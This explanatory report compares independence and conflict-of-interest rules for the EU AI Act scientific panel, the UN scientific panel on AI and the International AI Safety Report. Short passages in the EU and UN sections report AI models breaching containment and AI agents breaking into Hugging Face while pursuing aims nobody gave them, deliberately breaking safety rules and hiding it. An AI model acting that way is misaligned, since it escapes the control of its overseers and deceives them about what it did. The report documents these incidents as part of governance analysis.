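# Independence rules for scientific panels that advise on AI

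## The three panels and what a conflict of interest is

A scientific advisory panel is a group of outside experts that a government or international organisation asks to assess the evidence on a technical subject. Climate science, medicine and food safety have had such panels for decades. Advanced AI now has three international panels: the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the European Union's AI Act (the EU panel), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), and the researchers behind the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). All three present themselves as independent. But many of the people who know most about advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it or taken money from them, so each panel needs a rule about its experts' links to those companies.

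The importance of an independence rule depends on what the panel can do. An expert who owns shares in an AI company can do a different kind of harm on a panel that helps start investigations than on one that summarizes research.

### The EU panel

*Article 68* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to set up a panel of independent experts to support enforcement of the Act. The Commission set the number of experts at 60 in its call for applicants (European Commission, 2025) and appointed them on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, meaning that they speak for themselves and not for an employer. According to the Commission, most work in academia, and the rest work in bodies linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

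Companies take part through a separate Advisory Forum, which also includes civil society and academia. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. Nobody expects the commercial co-chair to be free of commercial interests, but the 60 panel members must be independent of any provider. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name.

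The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can handle many different tasks. Under the Act, a systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most powerful models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The panel also advises on which models to classify as having systemic risk. This classification matters to companies because the Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the providers of those models. The panel can also seek information from companies, but only through the Commission.

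Members also help develop the tests and benchmarks the AI Office uses to measure what a model can do. On request, they assist national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the rules for products on sale.

The panel cannot fine a company or take a model off the market. The Commission makes those decisions, and its enforcement powers over the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Commission is short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people. The panel's 60 outside specialists are a large addition to a unit of that size, so their advice probably has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests.

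In its first months, the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting, on 9 October 2026, about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Uuk reports that a group of civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

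Suppose a member who worked on those questions held shares in one of the two companies. The member could make a question to that company easier, or one to its rival tougher. The member could also choose not to raise an alert, which would be harder to detect because there would be nothing to review. Members may also see confidential company material, which Article 68 requires them to protect. Some of it would be very useful to a competitor.

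### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years, again in a personal capacity. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need. Military AI is outside their remit. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner (United Nations, *FAQ*).

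The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may tell governments that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, but not which law to pass in response. The warning about safeguards is the central one in the panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026. Governments discussed the report a few days later in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum. The next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027.

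The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no formal power over any company. It cannot set rules, enforce standards or demand documents. Even so, less than seven months after its first meeting, it published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more worried that the way developers now train agents can leave an agent pursuing aims that nobody gave it, deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding that it has done so.

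A member with a financial stake in OpenAI would have had a reason to emphasize the cybersecurity, which a company can fix fairly easily, over the training methods, which are the core of its business. There is no sign that this happened. But no UN official reviews or approves the panel's findings. This protects members from pressure from diplomats, but it also means that nobody above them would catch a slanted finding before publication.

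### The Safety Report and its layers

The Safety Report is older than both panels and looser in form. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Two shorter updates followed that autumn. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), on capabilities, bears the date 15 October, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management, 25 November. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. No further edition or update had appeared by early December 2026. (The Australian web pages show a revision date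 of June 2026, but the updates on them are the ones from 2025.)

The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. It makes no policy recommendations. It has no standing membership with a fixed term, because the Chair appoints writers for each report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and "the expert group" could mean any of several groups listed at the front of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had very different amounts of control over the text.

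| Layer | Who they were in the 2026 edition | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Bears ultimate responsibility for the report and leads the writing team |
| Writing team | 33 researchers: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 | Draft the report and, with the Chair, decide its content |
| Senior advisers | 24 prominent researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu | Comment on the consolidated draft |
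| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of governments and international organisations | Gives technical feedback on the consolidated draft |
| Outside reviewers | Subject specialists, civil-society groups and 18 industry organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Comment on drafts |
| Secretariat | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec | Runs the administration |

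The Expert Advisory Panel is the group that newcomers are most likely to mistake for the report's authors, because of its name, but it does not write the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. Many nominees are officials, but the July 2025 list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages also includes some academics and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. That list included a US nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among the participating countries.

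The Chair and the writers control the text. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. If the Expert Advisory Panel cannot agree on a point, the Chair settles it, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report and intended to revisit them before later ones, so the details may differ for the 2026 edition. That edition describes a similar arrangement, in which the writing team, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content.

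The same link to a company therefore matters more in some layers than in others. When an OpenAI employee comments on a draft as an industry reviewer, everyone knows whom the reviewer works for, and the writers are free to ignore the comment. A lead writer's stake in OpenAI would be more serious, because the writers choose which studies to rely on. The 2024 procedures let them cite work that has not been peer reviewed, since the field moves too fast to wait for it, and much of that work comes from the companies themselves. A writer's conflict of interest would show, if at all, in which company papers the writers trusted and how firmly they stated a risk.

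Some people also serve on more than one body. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is an ordinary member of the EU panel. Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix helped to write the 2026 Safety Report and sit on the EU panel, as does Fredrik Heintz, one of the report's senior advisers. A single consulting contract or shareholding can therefore fall under two or three sets of rules.

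### Ties, conflicts and bias

A town council asks a surveyor to compare bids for a new school roof. The surveyor's brother owns one of the roofing firms. That family link is a tie, and it exists whatever the surveyor is working on. It becomes a conflict of interest when the surveyor starts to compare the bids, because any sensible resident could then doubt the result. If the council asks the same surveyor to inspect a footbridge in which the brother has no stake, the tie doesn't create a conflict.

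Whether the surveyor is biased is a separate question. The surveyor may choose the brother's firm only because it made the best offer, or may mark it down for fear of looking unfair, which would be a bias against it. The council can't tell, but it can have somebody else compare the bids. Stepping out of a decision in this way is called recusal.

The same terms apply to the AI panels. A tie is any link between an expert and an AI company, such as a job, contract, grant, shareholding or close relative's interest. A conflict of interest is a tie that may compromise the expert's independent judgement on the matter at hand, or that people may reasonably see as compromising it. Bias is an actual leaning in the expert's judgement. Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion, draft or vote because of a conflict.

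"The matter at hand" is harder to define in AI than in roofing. A few companies lead the field and compete directly, so someone who owns shares in Anthropic also has a stake in what happens to OpenAI. They also have a stake in general questions, such as how readily the EU should class models as posing systemic risk. If they recused themselves only from questions about Anthropic, much of the conflict would remain.

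Official texts do not always distinguish between the terms. The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest", which can include financial, professional or personal ties that might make them less impartial or independent. Read literally, this requires candidates to decide which of their ties might sway them before they report any, and people are poor judges of that. Article 68 of the AI Act divides the work more sensibly. Each expert draws up a declaration of interests, a signed list of ties, and the AI Office is responsible for managing and preventing potential conflicts.

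Conflicts of interest don't always involve companies. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Company ties are a harder problem for the three panels because the companies have so much of the expertise.

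How a tie looks matters even when the expert's judgement is sound, because almost nobody who uses a panel's work can check it. A minister who reads that safeguards are falling behind cannot repeat the analysis, and has to decide whether to trust the people who did it. When the UN panel was appointed, the United Kingdom called trust in its independence one of the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy. *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that independence is what gives the panel its value, and that without it the panel is hard to tell from the many interest groups already active in AI governance. The paper also argues that the panel has to show how it secures its members' independence, even if they are independent in fact.

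Conflicts of interest also create a practical problem for the EU panel. A company under investigation has a strong incentive to look for flaws in how the case began, and an undisclosed tie between a panel member and a competitor would be an obvious flaw to cite, even if the alert was entirely correct.

Because the definition of a conflict covers appearances, anyone who dislikes a panel's conclusions can claim that some member looks compromised. A company could use a trivial tie, such as a travel grant from years ago, to discredit a critic. The definition therefore includes the word "reasonably", which makes the test what a fair-minded person who knew the facts would think. People will still disagree about where that line falls. The rules have to be based on ties because nobody can inspect an expert's motives, but an expert can list ties and someone else can check them. Such rules will sometimes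 exclude a person whose judgement was sound, and they will fail to exclude an expert who has strong prejudices about the industry but no ties to it.

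## What counts as being independent of an AI company

Only the EU panel excludes people because of a tie to an AI company. The UN panel only asks candidates to report their conflicts of interest. The Safety Report calls its writers independent because they control the text, a criterion that does not depend on who pays them. The same scientist can therefore be independent enough for the UN panel and the Safety Report but ineligible for the EU panel.

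### The EU bar on employees and contractors

Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, experts on the scientific panel must be able to show that they are independent of every AI provider, but the Act does not define independence. The European Commission supplied a test in Article 10(2) of its detailed rules for the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). During the two-year term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider".

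The sentence ends with "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". These words have two possible meanings, and how much the rule forbids depends on which one applies.

The words about affecting an expert's independence can be read in two ways. They may limit the Commission's ban to those jobs and contracts that could affect independence, in which case a member could pay a provider 20 euros a month for a chatbot without breaking the rule. Or they may explain why experts may have no job or contract with a provider at all, in which case the chatbot subscription is a breach.

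The filter is the better reading, at least for contracts. The comma before "which" favours the explanation, since careful writers of English omit it when a clause is meant to narrow the meaning, but the sentence is too clumsy for a comma to settle the matter. Grammatically, "which" could even refer to the term of office, and nobody thinks the length of the term is the danger. The regulation also exists in 24 equally authentic languages, and EU courts interpret doubtful wording in the light of its purpose. The Commission wrote in the preamble that the purpose is to avoid conflicts of interest when experts carry out their tasks. A reasonable person would see no such conflict in a subscription on the same terms as everyone else's.

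The drawback of not banning all contracts with providers is that somebody has to decide which ones matter. A consultant who works ten days a year for a provider might argue that the work has never swayed them, an argument that a flat ban would have ruled out. The argument is weak because the rule uses the word "could", so the Commission need only show that the contract might have an effect.

The flat ban appears in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which invited people to apply. The call omits the closing words, so a candidate may not be an employee of a provider or have a contract with one, whatever the contract's effect. The Commission's press notice, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), puts the rule more briefly, requiring experts to "remain independent of any AI provider".

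The call also required candidates to meet the condition both when they applied and during the term. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, more than eight months before the Commission appointed the panel. A company researcher willing to resign on appointment would have satisfied the regulation, but the call required them to resign before applying, without knowing whether they would be appointed.

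If the two texts conflict, the regulation would normally prevail, because the call is only a notice issued under it. But Article 3 of the regulation requires the Commission to select experts on the criteria in the call, so the call's stricter wording could legitimately exclude an applicant. Once someone becomes a member, the regulation's wording applies again, including the closing words. Perhaps the Commission wanted a stricter test for applicants than for members. More probably, an official unintentionally changed the meaning while tidying up an awkward sentence.

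### The tougher draft of October 2024

The Commission's first draft was much stricter. The Commission published it on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quotes the draft's key provisions. Experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider", and the Commission was to select them for, among other things, "absence of conflict of interest".

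ICCL welcomed this but also wanted the regulation to state that anyone whose declaration revealed a conflict was ineligible. It also pointed out a contradiction in the draft. According to the preamble, the panel's chair and secretariat should consider "possible conflicts of interests" when they hand out tasks, but there would be nothing to consider if the selection had already ensured that no member had a conflict.

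In the final text of March 2025, the Commission resolved the contradiction by keeping the instruction about possible conflicts and dropping the requirement that there be none. It replaced the ban on financial and other interests with the bar on employees and contractors. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the change as a narrowing and adds that the new text does not expressly treat work for think tanks or rights holders as compromising. (The summary wrongly limits the bar to providers of general-purpose models, when providers of any AI system also count.) *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, still lists "no conflicts of interest" with providers as a condition of selection, which is closer to the draft than to the law.

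The Commission did not explain the change in the regulation's preamble. One likely reason is that the draft, taken literally, would have excluded almost anyone with a pension. It set no minimum for a financial interest, and any fund that tracks the stock market owns shares in Microsoft and Alphabet. Another is the limited supply of experts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that advanced expertise on those risks is scarce worldwide. It also wanted the selection criteria to mention understanding or experience of training methods and model testing, and much of that experience comes from working in companies.

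These are good reasons to soften a total ban, but they don't explain why the Commission lifted the ban on large shareholdings too, when it could have kept it for those above a set amount.

### How far "provider" and "contract" reach

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI provider covers public authorities and private individuals as well as companies like OpenAI and Google, even if they give their systems away for free. A hospital that develops a diagnostic tool and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider, as can a tax office that commissions a chatbot or a student who releases a translation app.

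A university that trains a language model and lets anyone download it under the university's name fits the definition of a provider, so everyone on its staff is a provider's employee, even in unrelated departments such as history. Taken literally, the bar would shut out the staff of universities that build public alternatives to the companies' models, including some of the few people with hands-on experience and no company salary.

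There are two ways to avoid excluding academics whose universities release AI models, but neither fully solves the problem. The first is the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Some university releases will qualify, but a model that businesses can build into their products is harder to fit under the exemption. The second is to apply the filter to employment as well as to contracts. A professor's job could affect their judgement if the panel were assessing their own university's model, but hardly otherwise. However, a company employee could then ask for the same case-by-case treatment. Officials would probably refuse, but the text gives no reason for treating the two differently. Most of the panel's members work in academia, so the Commission presumably does not apply the literal reading to every university that has put its name to an AI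 tool.

The term "contractual relationship" has a similar problem. Researchers who test models usually do so through a paid account with the company, and they enter a contract when they accept the account's terms. A rule that counted such contracts would exclude the people best able to do the panel's work. The term plainly covers a consultancy agreement or a paid seat on an advisory board.

Some agreements are harder to judge. A company may give a researcher access to an unreleased model, or free computing time, if the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement. The researcher receives no money, but the company can end the arrangement at any time, so a researcher whose next paper depends on it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The filter rightly directs the Commission to consider whether the contract could affect the expert's independence, but it doesn't settle that question.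 Exempting ordinary customer contracts from the definition would still leave these cases open.

### What the bar leaves out

The independence requirement covers only current ties to AI companies. A person who left an AI company the week before applying meets it, because the regulation has no cooling-off period. A member who hopes to join a company when the term ends also meets it.

It also does not cover ownership. A founder who has left the company but still owns a tenth of it is not an employee, and owning shares does not make the founder a contractor. And it covers only the expert's own contracts, not money that passes through an institution. When a company funds a university laboratory, the university usually signs the agreement, and the professor who runs the laboratory is not a party to it. When a company hires a think tank or a testing firm, the staff have contracts only with their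 employer.

The institutional route may be the most important of these. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a letter sent before the Commission published its draft, argued that AI providers had spent years investing in think tanks and academia to indirectly influence the people who enforce the law. The letter is advocacy, and a grant does not prove that its recipient has been won over. But if ICCL is even partly right, the Commission has barred the most visible kind of tie and left the most common kind to be dealt with separately.

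The Commission can reject a candidate who passes the specific test on jobs and contracts, because Article 10(2) first imposes a general duty to be independent of providers. The Act's own condition is also general, and an implementing regulation cannot loosen the law it implements. The Commission could therefore find the founder with a tenth of the company insufficiently independent, even though the founder passes the specific test. Candidates must also declare a much wider set of interests. Officials judge these case by case, including shares and grants, whereas the law itself determines whether a job with a provider rules a candidate out.

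### The UN panel: from "encourages" to "requires"

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, bars anyone who works for the UN system from sitting on the panel. It has no such rule for company employees, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* did not add one, so a research director at OpenAI may apply even though a statistician at UNESCO may not. The rule makes sense if the main worry is that the UN might steer its own panel, but it does not address steering by companies.

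The resolution allows no more than two panel members to share a nationality or an affiliation. This limits a single company to two employees on the panel, but five companies with two employees each could still hold ten of the 40 seats. The Assembly did not define "affiliation", so it is unclear whether a parent company and its subsidiary count as one, or how to count someone who works for both a university and a company.

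Every other independence rule depends on disclosure, and governments changed their position on it during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, called for independent experts chosen for merit and impartiality but did not require them to disclose anything. The first full draft, in March, added that duty. Under the text reproduced in ICC (2025), a response from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, all candidates "shall provide full disclosure" of financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

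The chamber welcomed disclosure and asked that the panel include scientists from the private sector, because many AI breakthroughs happen there. Other groups wanted to limit industry's influence. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), which civil-society organisations signed, asked for disclosure to continue after appointment, to guard against capture by companies. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin School, proposed allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. Later drafts included continuing disclosure. The governments never adopted a limit on the number of experts with industry ties, although it would have been an obvious compromise between a ban and no rule.

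The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* no longer requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and only "encourages" them to do so. However, it covers a broader range of conflicts than any other version, including all "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest".

The third revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) of 24 June, required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but removed the words "actual, potential and perceived". It also added the bar on UN staff and a cap of two members per nationality. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported stronger language on conflicts of interest. The language was stronger in making disclosure mandatory, but it narrowed what candidates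 had to disclose.

The loss of the word "perceived" matters most. A candidate who once did paid consulting for an AI company might be certain that it does not affect their impartiality. A duty to disclose perceived conflicts would still cover the consulting, because other people might disagree. The adopted wording requires the candidate to disclose conflicts, including interests that "may affect" impartiality, so the candidate could leave the consulting out in good faith. The March draft was also better here because it covered interests rather than conflicts, which left the candidate less to judge.

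The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* replaced the limit per nationality with a limit per affiliation. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks, circulated it as the final draft on 17 July and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The adopted resolution, however, has both limits.

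The United Nations says the panel is independent because its members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. But a member who serves in a personal capacity can still draw a salary from an AI company. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, António Guterres called the panel "fully independent". That is a fair description of its relationship to the UN, whose officials do not approve its findings, but the resolution contains no rule that would make the panel fully independent of companies.

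### The Safety Report: independence as control of the text

The International AI Safety Report 2026 explains its writing team's independence in one sentence: under the Chair's leadership, the team "jointly had full discretion over its content". Someone employed by an AI company could also meet that standard.

The standard excludes outside interference. Neither the governments that nominate the Expert Advisory Panel nor the companies that review drafts can make the writers change a sentence. This protection is valuable because governments commissioned the report, and many of them want to attract the industry it covers. But it does not stop a writer, who has the same discretion as everyone else on the team, from toning down a finding without being asked.

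The report's summary uses "independent" even more loosely. In it, Bengio and colleagues credit the guidance of over 100 "independent experts", including nominees of governments and international organisations. Many of those nominees are officials, so the word here cannot mean having no employer with a stake in the subject.

The UK government's 2024 principles came closer to a rule about ties. Under them, reports should be open about contributors' interests and weigh evidence objectively and impartially. The principles exclude nobody, and the Chair decides who writes. None of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition gave a leading AI developer as an affiliation, and those companies appear only among the reviewers. That reflects the Chair's choices, and another Chair could choose differently under the same principles. A list of current affiliations also doesn't show shares or former jobs.

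### Five candidates under three rules

Suppose five people with the necessary expertise want to join each panel. For the Safety Report, they are applying to the writing team. The company in the table sells a general-purpose model in the EU.

| Candidate | EU panel | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, a research director at the company | Barred as an employee | Eligible. Must disclose the job, and only one colleague could join her | Eligible if the Chair appoints her. The report should reveal the job |
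| Tomas, a professor whose laboratory has a grant from the company | Not barred if only the university signed the grant agreement. No clear answer if he signed it too | Eligible. No clear answer on whether he must disclose a grant he thinks harmless | Eligible. The report should reveal the grant |
| Leila, an employee of an evaluation firm that the company has hired to test its model | No clear answer. Her own contract is with the firm, but she may have signed the company's access terms | Eligible. No clear answer on whether she must disclose her employer's client | Eligible. No clear answer on whether her employer's client counts as her interest |
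| Marek, a former employee who still holds shares | Not barred for the shares. No clear answer if he is still bound by an agreement with the company | Eligible. Should disclose the shares | Eligible. The report should reveal the shares |
| Ruth, a publicly funded academic with no ties | Not barred, unless her university counts as a provider | Eligible, with nothing to disclose | Eligible, with nothing to reveal |

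The rules of the UN panel and the Safety Report would allow all five. Those rules can reveal differences between Ines and Ruth, but whoever picks the members decides whether to prefer Ruth.

In the EU column, the bar separates the candidates by the legal form of their ties, not by how much they stand to gain. Marek may have most of his savings in the company, and the bar would still not exclude him. If Leila left her firm and did the same testing as a freelancer, for a few hundred euros, she would have a contract with a provider and would almost certainly be excluded. Officials can check legal form quickly, which makes the bar a reasonable first test, but it is a poor measure of independence because it doesn't account for the size of a tie.

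The words missing from the call also matter in Marek's case. People who leave technology companies commonly remain bound by a confidentiality agreement, and some have continuing agreements about their shares. These are contracts with a provider. Under the regulation, the Commission can ask whether such an agreement could affect his judgement. A promise to keep technical secrets probably would not, while a promise never to criticise the company obviously would. Under the call, either promise disqualifies him, and similar agreements disqualify most other people who have ever worked at such a company. If the Commission had applied its call to the letter, it would have turned the bar on current ties into a bar on past ones, although nobody had decided to make that change.

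Even Ruth might not count as independent. She has no grant, shares or former employer in the industry, but she pays for a chatbot because she studies how chatbots fail. Under the wording of the call, that subscription is a contractual relationship with a provider.

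## What experts must declare and who sees it

The EU's bar on jobs and contracts with AI providers does not cover shares, grants, past jobs or relatives. Those ties should be disclosed in a declaration of interests. The three panels differ even more on these declarations than on who may serve. Members of the EU panel fill in a long form that anyone can download. Members of the UN panel must also disclose their conflicts of interest, but it is unclear to whom, and the UN's web page about the members has no declarations. The Safety Report's founding principles include a commitment to transparency about interests but no procedure for providing it.

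### The EU form, heading by heading

The European Commission attached the form to its 2025 call for applicants. Applicants answer yes or no under eight headings and give details for each yes. If they leave the details out, the Commission rejects the application.

| Heading | Period | What the expert must list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Past five years | Jobs, advisory work, unpaid posts and legal work for organisations with an interest in the panel's field |
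| 2. Managing and advisory bodies | Past five years | A part in such an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its output |
| 3. Research support | Past five years | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships and non-monetary support, whether to the expert or to the expert's research institution |
| 4. Financial interests | Current | Investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or voting rights of 5% or more |
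| 5. Intellectual property | Current | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Past five years for testimony, no stated limit for posts | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and posts that involved representing interests or defending an opinion |
| 7. Close family | No stated limit | Relatives' interests that could seem to undermine the expert's independence |
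| 8. Other information | No stated limit | Anything else that could seem to undermine it |

Heading 1 covers unpaid posts in any organisation, including governments and charities, but it covers paid work only for a "legal entity", which the form defines as a business or another organisation with significant commercial funding. Taken literally, this means that a volunteer adviser to a campaign group without such funding must declare the post, while the group's salaried director need not. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, and the answer box has room for both kinds of organisation.

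The form covers most of the interests that the bar does not. Tomas, the professor whose laboratory has a grant from an AI company, must report the grant under heading 3 even if only his university signed the agreement, because the heading covers money that went to his institution. It probably also covers free computing time and early access to a model, which are non-monetary support. It is less clear whether "his institution" means his laboratory or the whole university. Tomas can answer for his laboratory from memory, but to answer for the university he would need to know about every grant that any interested company gave to any department over five years, because the form sets no minimum amount.

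Marek, the former employee who kept his shares, must declare his old job if he left it within the past five years, and his shares if they are worth more than €10,000.

Heading 5 covers a different kind of gain. A member who holds a patent on a method for marking AI-generated images would profit if the AI Office recommended that method to every provider, even if the member had never dealt with an AI company.

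Heading 6 also covers more than company ties. An academic who testified to a parliament for a civil-society group has to report it, just like one who testified for an industry association. But the question under the heading is narrower than the heading suggests. Experts must declare whom they have spoken for but almost nothing about their own beliefs, so someone who writes a weekly newspaper column calling for the closure of OpenAI, in their own name and holding no post, has nothing to list.

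By signing the declaration, the expert also promises to report any change promptly, including "upcoming activities". A member who has accepted a job at an AI company that starts the day after their term ends would seem to have to report it, but a member who only hopes for such a job would not.

### What slips past the form

Heading 4 covers only current interests. An expert who sells €500,000 of shares in an AI company the day before signing can truthfully answer no, while an expert who left a junior job at the same company four years ago must answer yes. This is partly reasonable, because shares already sold can't make the expert any richer, while a former job can leave friendships and grudges. But someone who made a lot of money from a company may well think kindly of it, and could buy shares again after the term ends. A member of the public reading the form would not know about either.

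The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so an expert with €9,000 in each of five AI companies has €45,000 invested in the industry but declares none of it under heading 4. Some threshold is still necessary so that experts don't have to declare ordinary pension savings, and few professors own more than €10,000 of a single technology company through an index fund.

The threshold can also be hard to apply. A holding of €8,000 can pass it just because the share price rises. Shares in an unlisted company have no daily market price, and the form gives no method for valuing them. The form also doesn't mention stock options, which AI companies commonly give their staff.

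The form may also reveal little about the size of a tie. For a consultancy, the expert enters the activity, the dates, the client's name and a description, but the form has no column for the fee. A €500 talk and a €500,000 contract can therefore look similar unless the expert volunteers the figure. The box for investments has no column for their value either.

The definition of close family covers only a spouse or registered partner, the children of either, and the expert's parents. It excludes siblings and unmarried, unregistered partners, even after 20 years together. A member whose sister runs the policy department of an AI company would have to think to declare this under heading 8.

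Leila works for a firm that tests models for an AI company. Under heading 1, she must declare her job and name her employer, but not her employer's clients, and a fee for testing is not obviously "research support". The AI company indirectly pays part of her salary but might not appear anywhere on her form.

Some of these gaps probably exist because the Commission did not design the questions for AI. Yeung (2023) answered almost the same opening question about jobs and consultancies in a declaration for another EU science-advice body, so the Commission seems to have used a common template. That saves work, and the form will be familiar to experts who have advised the EU before. But a form written with AI companies in mind would have included a question about whether the expert has promised never to criticise a former employer.

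Experts will declare everything in this list under heading 8 only if they notice what might look bad about themselves. Relying on them to notice is also the main weakness of the UN's disclosure rule. Headings 1 to 4 are the strongest part of the form because experts answer them with facts.

### Who reads the EU form, and for how long

Officials at the AI Office read the forms first. According to the privacy statement attached to the call, they also check applicants against publicly available information, such as their publications. They then decide whether any of the interests amounts to a conflict. The Commission's guidance assures applicants that a yes on the form does not disqualify them automatically, which it could hardly do, given how many of them must answer yes to something. (If the officials do find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or restrict what the member works on.)

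After the appointment, the panel's Secretariat takes over the job of spotting conflicts. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the AI Office runs the Secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The AI Office is therefore both the main reader of the declaration forms and the main user of the panel's advice. If it badly needs a specialist in cyberattacks, for example, it has a reason to read that specialist's form generously. It may not do so, but the possibility is a good argument for letting other people read the form too.

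Experts have to update their declarations just before the Commission appoints them or puts them on the reserve list, and again whenever their circumstances change. The first update mattered because of the long wait between applications and appointments. The regulation does not require a yearly renewal, so a member whose laboratory receives a new grant halfway through the term has to remember to declare it.

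Members sign one later declaration, before they receive confidential information that the Commission has obtained from a company. In it, they must promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and explain how they will protect it. That would be a natural time to ask whether they have acquired a stake in the company or one of its rivals, but the regulation does not include the question.

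Article 68 of the AI Act, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the declarations to be public. The European Commission publishes them on its page for the panel, in a single downloadable file that also contains the members' biographies.

The Commission has also promised the experts that it will use technical measures to keep their declaration forms out of search results. A journalist who knows about the panel can still get the forms in a minute, but one who is investigating an AI company and has never heard of the panel may never learn that one of the company's shareholders sits on it.

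This restriction is easy to defend because the forms can include financial details about a member's spouse or parents, who did not apply to join the panel. It would be unkind to make those details the first result of a search for their names. The Commission requires members to warn their relatives about the publication, but the relatives cannot prevent it.

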